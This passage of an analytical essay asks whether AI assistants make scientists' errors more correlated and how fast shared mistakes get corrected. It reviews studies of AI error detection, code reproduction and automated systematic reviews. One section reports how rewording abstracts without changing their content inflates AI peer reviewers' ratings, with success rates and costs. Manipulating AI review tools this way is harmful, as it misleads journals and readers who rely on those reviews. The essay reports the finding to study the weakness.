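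The essay contrasts this with human research, where it says errors are "largely uncorrelated." It gives no data for this claim, which is contradicted by shared errors such as the count of 48 human chromosomes, the low values for the speed of light and the candidate genes for depression. Jeannot concedes that psychology and medicine had shared assumptions, but adds that these were eventually tested against reality and by independent replication. That is true, though it often took decades.

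The argument doesn't require assistants to make experts more alike, because the people who corrected shared errors often came from outside the field. Suppose a field has 50 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, which makes them equivalent to about 2.4 independent judges. Adding five outsiders with unrelated errors raises the total to 7.4, if everyone's answers are suitably weighted. But if all 55 people use the same assistant, and the outsiders' errors become as correlated with the experts' and with each other's as the experts' already are, the total falls back to about 2.4. The group then loses two-thirds of its independent information, even though the experts' errors are no more correlated than before.

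Experiments would still provide an independent check. If AI agents had designed the CAST trial of heart drugs, the extra deaths would still have appeared in the data. But a shared assumption could lead every assistant to think the trial was unnecessary, or to misinterpret its result. Several assistants with the same expectations might attribute the deaths to chance, as Hampton's team did in a trial of a similar drug.

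Jeannot also lists freedom from confirmation bias and from disciplinary blind spots among the advantages of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the agents share blind spots. There is some evidence that AI can avoid disciplinary blind spots. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to the essay, it used tools from another branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. A model trained on every field can therefore sometimes contribute what an outsider would. It helps that mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author, which is seldom possible for a claim about diet or depression.

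### Whether AI adds to the correlation already there

Experts' errors were correlated long before AI, but assistants may make them more so. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. On 568 questions, the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that another study gives for human forecasters.

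That gap probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither is biased. A fair comparison would need models and individual people to answer the same questions.

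Spiro also checked whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but shared movement toward the truth could explain this. After accounting for that movement, the estimated influence was too small to distinguish from zero. But the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It also used the first forecast recorded after February 1, 2023, so people had only a few months to get used to ChatGPT.

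Even before the launch, the human forecasters' biases resembled the models' biases. The correlation across five subject areas was 0.87, although with only five points this could be chance. If the resemblance is real, the models probably learned these biases from people. Assistants would then add few new errors, but would pass old ones on to people who might otherwise have avoided them. This and the comparison between models and annotators suggest that heavy reliance on a few similar models would likely make people's errors more correlated. None of these studies measured how large that increase would be among working scientists.

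### Whether scientists will study fewer things

AI could also make errors last longer by steering scientists toward the same topics and methods, so that fewer people work where a contrary result might turn up. Jeannot expects this from large programs such as the Genesis Mission, a US government project that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by building AI into research. Its priorities include energy, materials and biology, but not climate science. Work outside such programs would become slower by comparison and harder to fund. Jeannot's essay gives no measurements of this narrowing, and leaving out climate science was a political choice that a government could make without AI.

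More direct evidence comes from tasks with no single right answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which the code a model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from, and changing the model's settings did not solve the problem. If thousands of scientists ask similar assistants what to study next, many will probably get similar suggestions. In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared all their results sometimes abandoned a good treatment too early, and giving everyone the same summary of the literature could have a similar effect.

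But scientists don't have to take the suggestions, and the forecasters on Metaculus showed no clear sign of copying the models. An assistant can also make it easier to try a method from another field, as happened in the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. It is hard to tell which effect is larger by comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't, because early users probably work on subjects with plenty of data, where AI is most useful. Their topics could look narrower even if the assistants didn't influence their choice.

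## How well AI tools find errors in published research

AI assistants can also check published papers, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. Some errors are slips, which break a rule the field accepts, as when a table contradicts the text or a proof skips a necessary step. Others are premises the whole field shares, such as the belief that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. An early paper on flecainide could have shown that the drug suppressed extra beats without making a single slip, so even a perfect check for slips would not have revealed that the premise was wrong.

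Studies of AI error detection mostly test for slips, because researchers need an agreed answer to score a tool against. The detection rate is the share of errors that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors rather than false alarms. The detection rate means little without the precision, because a tool could find every error by flagging every sentence.

### Slips in AI conference papers

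*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers that two leading AI conferences and a journal had published since 2018. One copy of the model looked for mistakes on points that have a clear right answer, such as formulas and calculations, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms. The tool flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics.

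The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83 percent. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the tool found 60 percent of them. If both rates hold for all 2,500 papers, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 flags × 0.83 / 0.60) and gets about 0.8 false alarms. If the false alarms fall at random, the tool would flag a flawless paper about half the time, so a flag on its own is weak evidence against any particular paper.

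Most of the mistakes were minor. The human checkers thought 86 of the 263 might affect how readers understood the results. The tool had marked 76 as that serious, including 62 of the checkers' 86.

GPT-5 was instructed to ignore choices of experimental design, so it would not have flagged a correctly calculated study of depression genes with 345 participants, although such studies misled a whole field. The tool also relied on what it had learned in training. Without a search tool, it correctly flagged a paper for saying that a dataset contained 30 million pairs of items rather than about 0.3 million. If the usual figure in the literature had been wrong, this reliance on training could have led it to flag a paper that gave the right one.

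### Planted errors in economics and medicine

The first results on serious errors were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a 2025 test of AI models on 83 published papers with 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of them, and only 6 percent of the errors it reported were real. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors twice.

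Detection has improved quickly since then. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), at the University of Zurich, had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers about the effects of government policies. These were too many to check by hand, so they needed an automatic checker. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they drew up a list of error types and measured how many errors different models could find. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30 percent. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold.

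The 99 percent detection rate is for papers with one error each, and models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 99 percent. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which results a person could skip checking.

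Their ideal checker would confirm that a paper used the data and statistical method it describes and got the estimate it reports. A paper could pass these checks and still be wrong if economists who use that method share a false assumption about when it works.

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California compared AI models with human reviewers of medical research. The human results came from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial papers without knowing that researchers had planted methodological errors in them. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the reviewers found 27 percent of the errors, while the 15 models found 53 to 96 percent and took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best.

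A model might do well on the 2008 papers because its training data included material about them. Rust's team therefore planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026, as Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Opus 5.5 found 99 percent of the errors in these newer papers, so memory probably does not explain its success. Two other Claude models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. Models from the same company could be biased toward Opus 5.5, though the key limits this bias.

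These results are a large advance on those from less than a year earlier. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials and found that they could not reliably detect missing information or flaws in method.

But current models can also do badly. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 papers published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and asked four models for ordinary peer reviews. The best model found 60.5 percent of the flaws and the worst found 17 percent. When the models reviewed the original papers, they recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for every paper, so its recommendations couldn't help an editor tell which papers had problems.

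Hamroun treats harsh reviews of the original papers as a sign of low specificity, meaning that the models object to sound work. This is only partly fair, because prestigious journals publish flawed papers. But the share of harsh verdicts on the same papers ranged from 17.5 to 100 percent across models, so at least some of the models must have been badly calibrated.

| Test | Errors | Detection rate |
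|---|---|---|
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | Real errors that led to corrections or retractions | 21% for the best model, near zero for the others |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Planted slips in AI papers | 60% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One error in each economics paper | About 30% in early 2025, 99% in July 2026 |
| Rust's team | Planted errors of method in clinical trials | 53–96% on the 2008 papers |
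| Hamroun | One planted flaw in each journal article | 17–60.5% |

Some of these differences probably come from the task and the choice of models. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that a prompt to find the error in a paper reveals that there is one. A model asked to review the paper must also decide whether anything is wrong, which is harder and closer to real use. Some planted errors are also too easy to find. A model can catch a flipped sign by checking whether the algebra is consistent, without understanding the physics. Abram suggests planting errors that keep the algebra consistent, such as a formula used under conditions where it does not hold.

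Researchers can plant only errors that they recognize, so none of these detection rates applies to false premises that they also believe. One possible test would use premises that scientists once accepted but have since rejected. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1970 and ask it how infants should sleep.

### The claim of 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 Casey Handmer announced on X that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The project had indexed about 150,000 papers and "audited" 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), a computer scientist's reply, said that the 50,000 had received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and that this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers, including 200 chosen because they were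 the most cited.

Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list was about a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies changes over time. According to the list, the simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed calibrations, which are ways of estimating the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy from its light. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous, but found that the evidence supported it. The proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid because it is known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written a later one that criticized its claim.

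Durrett concludes that many of the 872 claimed errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that people are now spending their time correcting it. The examples support this, but they don't show how many of the 872 claims are wrong, because Torrey picked papers he knew and looked at only a few. Astronomers could estimate the share by checking a random sample. If they checked 50 claims and found half wrong, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

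Torrey's reply also appeals to what astronomers generally do, and experts have defended shared errors in the same way. Here the practice has a stated reason that an outsider could check. Without that reason, an outsider would struggle to tell whether an AI had misunderstood a field or found an error its experts share.

False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare and the literature is huge. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University describes a search he led for invented references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. His team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, which implies between 2,600 and 4,100 in total. The papers contained 125 million references, so a tool that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand would have produced about 125,000 false alarms, at least 30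 for every invented reference. Topaz's team needed several rounds of checks, including some by people, to reach 91 percent accuracy.

### Running the experiments again

An AI agent can also download a paper's code and data and run the analysis again. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that a US company did this in July 2026 for all 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 92 contained at least five claims that the agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 40 percent of a paper's claims for 34 of the 92 papers, and more than 80 percent for only 8.

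The article describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, but a failed attempt does not show that a result is false. Some papers had incomplete code or needed software versions that no longer worked together, and four depended on AI models that their owners had since taken offline. People also find this work hard. In an earlier test that Abram cites, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41 percent when given 48 hours to rebuild the experiments in published papers from scratch.

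Some of the discrepancies were more serious. One paper's main advertised advantage was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 percent of its parameters trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of results from a particular AI judge, but its code contained neither that judge nor any way to produce the table. Reviewers would probably have missed both discrepancies because they seldom have time to run a paper's code.

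Rerunning a paper's code tests whether its results follow from its own materials, but the rerun keeps any assumption built into those materials. An agent that reran Robert Millikan's oil-drop analysis, for example, would have repeated his error in the electron's charge.

### Reviews that a better abstract can change

AI reviewers also respond to how a paper is written. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded paper abstracts without changing their scientific content. The most effective method succeeded about 38 percent of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had first suggested rejection. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88. The new abstracts also raised the scores for soundness, which should depend on the research itself. Rewording an abstract cost about a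 dollar and took five minutes.

The method worked without information about which model would review the paper, so using several models may not protect a journal. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) brought the problem to a wider audience in July. Gal's figures are for overall ratings by small, cheap models, so they do not show that a better abstract would stop a stronger model from finding a particular error.

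The weakness matters more as journals and conferences use AI more widely. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure tested. The paper also cites two studies at medical journals with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria. One large conference has already added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. If the same model writes all of those AI reviews, researchers need to learn only what that model rates highly. Those who did so would publish more and others might copy them, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of competing labs.

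### Mistakes in mathematics

In mathematics, people can quickly check many of an AI's objections. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had published with others in 2023 and had wondered about for some time. Five flags are too few to measure precision well, since a tool whose flags were right only half the time would get all five right about 3 percent of the time.

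A false theorem often has a counterexample, a specific case in which it fails. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, gives the results of an AI search for counterexamples in mathematics papers that their authors had posted online before peer review:

| Result of the search | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
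|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The share of papers with a major error fell by three-quarters, though only two of the later papers had one. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall this large about 2 percent of the time. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues have told him they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the improvement. But if authors used models similar to the one in the search, the later papers could contain just as many of the mistakes that all these models miss.

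### Proofs that contradicted what experts expected

AI may also have overturned a belief that many experts shared about how much work it takes to multiply two large tables of numbers, called matrices. The usual school method needs about n³ arithmetic steps for tables with n rows and n columns. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released what it says is an AI-generated proof that the limit is 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the proof is correct, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 4 if the limit were 2 and 8 with the school method.

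The proof has two halves. The first gives a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4. OpenAI had published this half in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The second half proves that no faster method is possible. The exponent is also formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

In October an internal Anthropic model had refuted two other beliefs. In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, it has to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could meaningfully lower these exponents, and used the assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified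 and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This makes both assumptions false, though for a list of a million numbers the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 percent of the steps, even ignoring any extra work the new method requires.

These beliefs are closer to shared premises than anything in the tests with planted errors, although experts knew that nobody had proved them. The models had presumably been trained on many papers that assumed these beliefs, but could still produce results that contradicted them. Nobody had to trust the models' judgment, because people can check a proof whether or not they hold the belief it overturns. Someone who was sure the exponent was 2 could go through the argument for 9/4 line by line and would have to find a false step or change their mind. Mathematicians'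 expectations have no effect on Lean's checker. People still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the one they care about, but that is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

A flawed answer can also be useful. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on a problem about how disordered materials suddenly become rigid, so they asked Claude. Its proof contained many errors, according to *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026), but the physicists saw that the approach was promising and used it to find a surprisingly simple solution.

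### Why medicine and social science are harder

A claim about patients or voters has no proof of this kind. An AI challenging such a claim could at most show that the existing evidence is weak or counts against it, and experts who share the premise could dispute that reading.

For some past errors, that might have been enough to prompt a better test. An assistant asked in 1970 to combine everything known about infants' sleeping positions could have found the warning in the two early studies within minutes, if it had looked beyond the manuals that recommended putting infants to sleep on their fronts, though someone would also have had to take the result seriously.

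For other errors, the decisive evidence did not yet exist. Before 2015, doctors had good reasons to question the advice to keep peanuts from infants, but reading the literature more carefully could not have replaced the LEAP trial.

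## Estimating how fast a bias shared by AI assistants would be corrected

The LEAP trial could reveal the mistake about peanuts, whatever its designers believed about early feeding, because it counted allergies. If the AI assistants most scientists use wrongly treated a certain blood marker as a predictor of heart attacks, researchers who followed their advice would run trials that measured the marker instead of heart attacks, and those trials could not reveal the mistake. The detection, acceptance and practice lags for such a mistake need separate estimates.

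### A simple model of detection

A short formula illustrates the detection lag, though it is too crude to be a forecast. Let N be the number of tests of the claim that researchers run each year, and s the share of those tests that are blind to the mistake. Each of the other tests contradicts the claim with probability p, and researchers publish a contrary result with probability q. If experts begin to doubt the claim after k published contrary results, the average wait is

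time = k / (N(1 − s)pq)

In the first case, k = 3, p = 35 percent and q = 10 percent. Researchers run ten tests a year and half are blind, so five could reveal the mistake. On average 1.75 of these do, and researchers publish 0.175 contrary results a year, or about one every six years. Publishing three takes about 17 years. In the other two cases below, AI assistants let researchers run ten times as many tests.

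| Tests per year | Share that are blind | Tests that could reveal the mistake | Contrary results published per year | Years until the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.175 | 17 |
| 100 | 98% | 2 | 0.07 | 43 |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 0.7 | 4 |

Running ten times as many tests speeds up detection only if the share of tests that can reveal the mistake falls less than tenfold. In the first case that share is 50 percent, so with 100 tests a year the break-even share is 5 percent. Detection is four times as fast if the share is 20 percent, but takes two and a half times as long if it is 2 percent, even with ten times as many tests.

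These waits are averages. If contrary results appear at random, the wait in the first case has about a 90% chance of being between 5 and 36 years.

Two of the inputs, power and q, have some basis in measurement. Ioannidis used 35 percent power for psychology, but reviews of the social sciences found an average of 24 percent for small effects, which would make every wait almost 50 percent longer. For q, journals reported roughly one in ten unfavorable trials of older antidepressants as unfavorable, compared with 47 percent for newer antidepressants. With q at 47 percent, the first wait shrinks to about 4 years, the second to about 9 years, and the third to about 11 months.

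The other inputs are guesses. Someone could count N for a particular claim, but nobody knows how far assistants will raise it. The right k varies, since one trial settled the peanut question while psychologists still dispute ego depletion years after a large replication. The share of blind tests, meaning tests that cannot reveal the mistake, matters most, and nobody has measured it. Studies of correlated errors show how often models choose the same wrong answer, but not how often that leads a scientist to run a blind test.

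The formula also ignores the blind tests, whose results would appear to support the claim. In the second case, researchers would run about 4,200 blind tests before they got three contrary results. Readers could easily dismiss three papers among thousands, so k would probably have to be larger and the wait longer.

The wait for a correction can be shortened even if nearly all research remains unable to detect the bias. In the second case, three more tests a year by people who avoid the shared assumption would cut the wait from 43 years to 17, and publishing every contrary result would cut it to about 4 without any extra tests.

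### What journals do with errors that AI finds

After someone publishes contrary evidence, journals and guideline panels have to act on it. Invented references are an easy case for journals, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,810 papers with at least one invented reference, including 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trials. Journals had retracted or corrected only about 45 of these papers (1.6 percent). None of the retractions were for the invented references, and none of the corrections fixed them.

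Some of those journals may not have had time to act, because invented references are mostly a recent problem. They were found in one of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 from 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Still, an editor can confirm in minutes that a reference is invented, and it would take far longer to show that a premise shared by a whole field is false.

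In mathematics, experts often know about a mistake that nobody has corrected in print. A co-author told Castillo-Ramirez about a faulty proof in a 2023 paper months before Castillo-Ramirez's AI check found the same fault. The post proposes a public record for each paper, listing reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. It also suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections.

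More checking would also add to a large backlog. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported in August that agents were finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Lacsina's *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* reports that one screening tool has flagged 250,000 cancer studies for signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. That is more than five times the number of retractions in the survey of ten publishers. If an editor needed ten hours to investigate each study, investigating them all would take about 1,250 years of full-time work.

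Journals also have trouble finding out who used AI. A study of 5,000 journals and 5 million papers, listed by Retraction Watch, found that AI policies had not reduced undisclosed use. If scientists don't say which assistant helped design a study, readers can't tell whether studies that agree are independent or relied on the same advice.

### Tests of automated systematic reviews

Most clinical guidelines rely on systematic reviews, which often take more than a year. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) notes that reviewers spend much of this time screening tens of thousands of search results by hand, and that about 15 percent of the data items they copy from studies contain errors, mostly minor.

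*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that does much of the work of a systematic review. In screening, it kept 96.7 percent of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7 percent for graduate-level researchers, and was about as good at rejecting irrelevant ones. It extracted data with 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 79.7 percent for people. A conference abstract on the same work reports that otto-SR redid and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have appeared after the original searches. After people checked the output, two reviews gained statistically significant results and one lost its significant result.

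These figures are impressive, but they come from the tool's developers. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used two models from one company, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for copying data. Two people examined every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews, but a mistake made by both otto-SR and the original review might not have appeared as a discrepancy. If journals publish mainly positive results, a faster review will reach an inflated estimate sooner.

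Other tests have been less favorable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compared automated data collection from 536 papers with a human review. Average accuracy per paper was about 78 percent with GPT-4.1 and 82 percent with GPT-5. Accuracy on individual items ranged from 32 to 100 percent and was lowest for complex or subjective items. Because accuracy was measured against the human review, some of the apparent mistakes may have been the reviewers'.

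Reviewers must also judge whether each study's methods can be trusted, and they would have the best chance of noticing a shared bias at this step. Otto-SR's judgments agreed closely with its reference answers. But the AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online collection of research on such tools, concludes that research has not shown that general-purpose models can make these judgments on their own.

Cochrane is running its own test, called CESAR, on about 15 review updates. In 2026 it announced that it had chosen two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, compares each tool with people doing the same work. It also lets the team add new tools or drop poor ones without starting again, which is useful because new models appear faster than most studies can finish. In its September methods report, Cochrane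 (2026) still expected the findings later in the year. Gartlehner, who leads the project, discloses a possible conflict of interest in slides on the study, which is that RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. The team planned to set its performance thresholds in advance, which limits how much the investment could affect the verdict.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which Cochrane and three similar organizations allow their authors to use AI. Authors must keep people in charge, show that the tool will not compromise the review, and report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment. Guidance from March 2026 lets reviewers use AI agents to explore the literature but not for the formal search. It also requires people to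 check any AI draft of a review's question or protocol. The US National Academies are updating their standards for reviews and held a session on AI tools in April, according to the program for *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026).

Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reader when only one person screens the search results, because a single person misses about 13 percent of relevant studies. The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss different studies. If the AI misses 3.3 percent, as otto-SR did, and its misses are unrelated to the person's, the two together miss about 0.4 percent. If the AI misses only studies that the person also misses, together they miss 3.3 percent.

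Automation should also make it cheaper to maintain living systematic reviews, which reviewers update as new studies appear. Guideline panels could then revise their advice continuously instead of every few years. However, experts took ten years to recommend antiplatelet drugs after heart attacks, and an instant review would have saved at most four of those years, because experts were slow to act even on a published review.

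### How far institutions set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organizational change will limit how fast AI affects society more than AI's capabilities will. The experts' delay over antiplatelet drugs fits this view. The three researchers see institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reform. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays their example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would ask whether trials can be redesigned. Two of the three had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

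In the historical cases, the detection lag was usually longer than the acceptance lag, which seems to count against this view. But institutions caused much of the detection lag too. Leading surgeons opposed a trial of radical mastectomy for years, and geologists had to wait for governments to pay for surveys of the sea floor. An AI assistant that proposed the right experiment at the time would not have helped much if the people needed to run it had refused.

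The view fits mathematics less well. Outside researchers re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices within two months, without needing patients, an ethics board or a large grant.

### One update for every copy

The best reason to expect faster correction is that a developer can change every copy of a model at once. Doctors have to learn of new advice one by one, which is partly why the 2017 peanut guidelines spread slowly. If all doctors relied on one assistant, an update could give them the new advice on the same day.

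Invented references may be a shared AI error that has already been largely corrected. In November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that they "may be a thing of the past." If that is right, developers largely removed this error about two years after it began to spread rapidly. That would be faster than most of the historical corrections, but the error was unusually easy to see, and the papers containing it are still in the journals.

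A capable model can also correct experts. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, on which GPT-6 Astra reached 98 percent accuracy for less than $3 a problem. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. At this price, models could check many published calculations that nobody has repeated.

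But an update shortens the detection lag only if the new model's answers happen to cast doubt on the assumption. Otherwise the developer has to learn about the mistake from someone else, and most developers would be reluctant to contradict medical guidelines before the experts did. An update can also spread a mistake. If parents in every country had asked the same assistant about peanuts in 2000, and its developer had updated it to follow the American Academy of Pediatrics, Israeli parents might have stopped giving peanut snacks to infants. Researchers would then have lost their comparison with Britain.

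Updates can destroy evidence as well, because nobody can rerun a study that depended on a model its developer has withdrawn.

Assistants could also slow correction by producing a lot of poor research. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and none met all the criteria scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. Papers like these would raise N in the formula while lowering p. If p fell tenfold, ten times as many tests would bring no gain. Experts would also have to spend time on false alarms, as astronomers did with the list of 872 supposed errors that Durrett criticized.

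AI assistants seem likely to shorten the practice lag most. They should also shorten the acceptance lag where panels are willing to act on faster reviews. They could shorten or lengthen the detection lag, depending mainly on how many tests don't rely on the shared assumption.

### Ranges for three kinds of claims

The estimates below are of the time from wide acceptance of a mistake to a change in practice, when most of the widely used assistants and many of the experts who use them share the mistake. They assume that the claim is important enough for people to test, that assistants keep improving, and that people still decide which trials to fund and which guidelines to issue. The estimates are judgments based on the formula and the historical cases, and there are perhaps two chances in three that the correction time for a given mistake would fall within its range.

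| Kind of claim | Detection lag | Acceptance lag | Practice lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable by proof or code | Days to 1 year | Weeks to 6 months | Days to 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| Testable by trials | 3 to 12 years | 6 months to 2 years | 6 months to 3 years | 5 to 15 years |
| Slow or noisy outcomes | 5 to 40 years | 4 to 15 years | 1 to 5 years | 15 to 50 years |

The ranges for the totals are a little narrower than the sums of the ranges for the three lags, because the lags would seldom all be at their shortest or all at their longest.

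When a proof or program can check a claim, a shared bias does little to keep a mistake from being corrected. Very long proofs are hard to learn from, but AI can also help shorten them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The range does not cover minor results that nobody bothers to check, or the time a journal takes to print a correction.

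For claims that need trials, much of the delay comes from waiting for patients' outcomes. The CAST trial of heart drugs revealed their danger within two years of enrolling its first patients, but the Women's Health Initiative took nine years, and LEAP had to follow children until they were five. Assistants could find the reasons for a trial sooner, help design it and analyze the results within hours. But they cannot shorten a five-year follow-up, and somebody must doubt the claim before anyone pays for a trial. The upper end of the estimate would be higher if assistants persuaded funders that the answer was already known.

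The range is widest for claims about effects that take decades to appear, such as those of a lifelong diet, or that are hard to separate from many other causes, such as those of a school policy. A single study is unlikely to settle such a claim, so its correction depends on contrary results accumulating, as in the formula. The table's range for the detection lag is close to the 4 and 43 years in the two cases with 100 tests a year. Those cases differ only in how many of the tests could reveal the mistake, 20 or 2. Experts can also argue for years about noisy evidence, as they have about saturated fat, and a developer would have no clear moment to update the assistants.
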